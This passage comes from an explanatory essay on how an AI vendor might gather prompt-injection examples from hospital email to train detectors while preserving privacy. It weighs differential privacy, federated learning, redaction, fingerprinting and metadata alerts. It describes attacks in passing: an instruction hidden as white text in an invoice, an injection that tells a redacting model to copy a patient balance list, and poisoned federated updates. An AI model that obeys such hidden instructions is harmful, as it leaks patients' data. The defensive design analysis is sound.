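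The vendor has to decide whether the privacy guarantee covers each email, each patient or each hospital. If it covers each email at ε = 1 and a patient appears in ten emails, the guarantee for that patient weakens to ε = 10. Protecting a hospital means treating its entire mailbox as one contribution, so the vendor would need many hospitals to get useful text. It would also need their permission, because a contract that bans training on customer content presumably bans step 2, however much noise the vendor adds.

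### Training at the hospital

In federated learning, the mail stays with the customer:

1. The vendor sends every hospital the same detector.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own labeled mail.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed numbers inside the detector, but no mail.
4. The vendor averages them into a new shared detector and repeats the process.

If hospital k has nₖ examples out of a total of n, and training produces the numbers wₖ, the usual average is

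w = Σ (nₖ/n) × wₖ.

*Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (2025) applies federated learning to injection detection. Three simulated customers with different mixes of prompts trained a simple classifier together. It classified every test prompt correctly, as did a classifier trained on all the data in one place.

A perfect score mostly suggests that the test was too easy to reveal a difference. Other detectors have scored close to 100% on familiar data and then failed on unfamiliar attacks. The experiment shows that three parties can train a detector without pooling their prompts, but it provides little evidence about whether thousands of hospitals could train one that catches an injection hidden in white text in an invoice.

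Labels would be a bigger problem than averaging. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google combines federated learning with artificial data in Gboard, its phone keyboard. A keyboard gets its labels with almost no extra work, because the next word the user types is the right answer to the model's prediction. But nothing the billing clerk does shows that an invoice contains an attack, so the hospital's copy of the detector would probably learn that the glove invoice is harmless.

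Keeping the mail at the hospital doesn't guarantee privacy either, since someone can sometimes reconstruct training data from the numbers a hospital sends back. The hospitals could encrypt those numbers so that the vendor sees only the average, or add noise for differential privacy. But encryption would make it harder to notice a criminal who signed up as a customer and sent numbers that taught the detector to ignore a certain phrase. Noise would also make the effect of such an attack hard to distinguish from chance.

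### Removing the private parts

The alternative is to keep the real attack and remove the private data around it. Language models can do much of the removal, but they miss some private data. Annamalai and colleagues checked the one-line summaries that models wrote in Clio's first stage. The instructions told the models to leave out personal information but didn't explicitly mention diseases or ages. With Claude Haiku 3, a small older model, 49% of the summaries still included the patient's disease and 22% included the patient's age. A newer model would probably do better.

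Readers can also often infer what is missing from the words that remain, as *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out.

An injection could also target the model that does the redacting. The attacker might end the white paragraph with an instruction to treat the patient balance list as part of the attack and copy it in full. The vendor would then add the patients' data to its training set, believing it was saving only the attacker's words. To reduce this risk, ordinary software could limit the extract to the outside sender's email, so the model couldn't copy from the files the agent opened.

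Some people might go further and say that an attacker's text deserves no privacy protection. The vendor would protect the hospital's words but could keep the white paragraph even if only one customer had received it. This would get around the threshold of 14.1, and few people would defend the attacker's privacy.

A vendor can't easily tell which words are the attacker's. In the earlier example of 10 million tool outputs, a vendor that kept whatever its detector flagged would collect 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless passages from its customers' mail. Real attacks can contain private facts too, because a carefully targeted one might mention a colleague's illness or an unpaid bill to sound convincing.

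The exception seems reasonable once a person at the hospital has confirmed the attack and checked it for such details, but by then the hospital can give permission instead.

### What encrypted services do

Messaging services with end-to-end encryption have to fight abuse without reading messages. Scheffler and Mayer's *SoK* reviews 119 papers on how they might do it. In one design, the service sends the recipient's device a spam filter that moves suspicious messages to a separate folder and reports nothing back. A hospital could likewise run a vendor's injection detector locally, before its agent opens the mail. This would protect the hospital without exposing its invoices, but the vendor would learn nothing.

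Other services check each file's fingerprint against those of known illegal images. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes fingerprints for prompt injections, so that separate AI services in one company can share warnings without sharing prompts. Nobody should be able to recover the original text from the fingerprint.

Fingerprints could help with attacks sent to many hospitals whose records are stored separately, as they can be under Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. If 50 hospitals reported similar fingerprints on the same morning, the vendor could warn the others and block further copies, but it would still have no text to train on. The glove invoice's fingerprint would match no others, because the attacker sent it only once.

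Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed services about which methods of detecting abuse work in practice. The 13 respondents covered services with billions of users, including WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. All used user reports and metadata (information about a message other than its content). They considered user reports the most useful way to detect most kinds of abuse. The main exception was child sexual abuse imagery, for which they strongly favored automated scanning of content.

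The sample is small and respondents rated their own methods, but the survey is good evidence that services can fight much abuse without reading everything. Prompt injection is harder in one respect, because the billing clerk never sees the white paragraph, so something has to alert the hospital first.

Metadata could provide that alert. A billing agent that reads an outsider's email, searches the file store, and then sends an attachment to a new address has done something unusual, whatever the email said. Software could detect this from the tool names and a yes-or-no record of whether the address is new. It would also flag some real requests from auditors, but the hospital could check those with a phone call.

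The hospital could then choose to share the white paragraph. Pfefferkorn found that services' reporting tools didn't consistently cover the kinds of abuse users might face, so the vendor should offer a specific way for customers to report injections and permit training on them. The vendor could also keep a fingerprint of each email its agent reads and check reports against those fingerprints, which would make it harder to submit an invented attack.

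Suppose 100 hospitals each receive a different targeted attack in a year. Alerts reach 60 of them, and a quarter of those confirm the attack and share it. The vendor gets 15 attacks, with labels and permission, whereas under the threshold rule it would almost certainly get none. However, all 15 would be attacks that had already been detected, and the vendor would still know nothing about the attacks on the 40 hospitals that received no alert.
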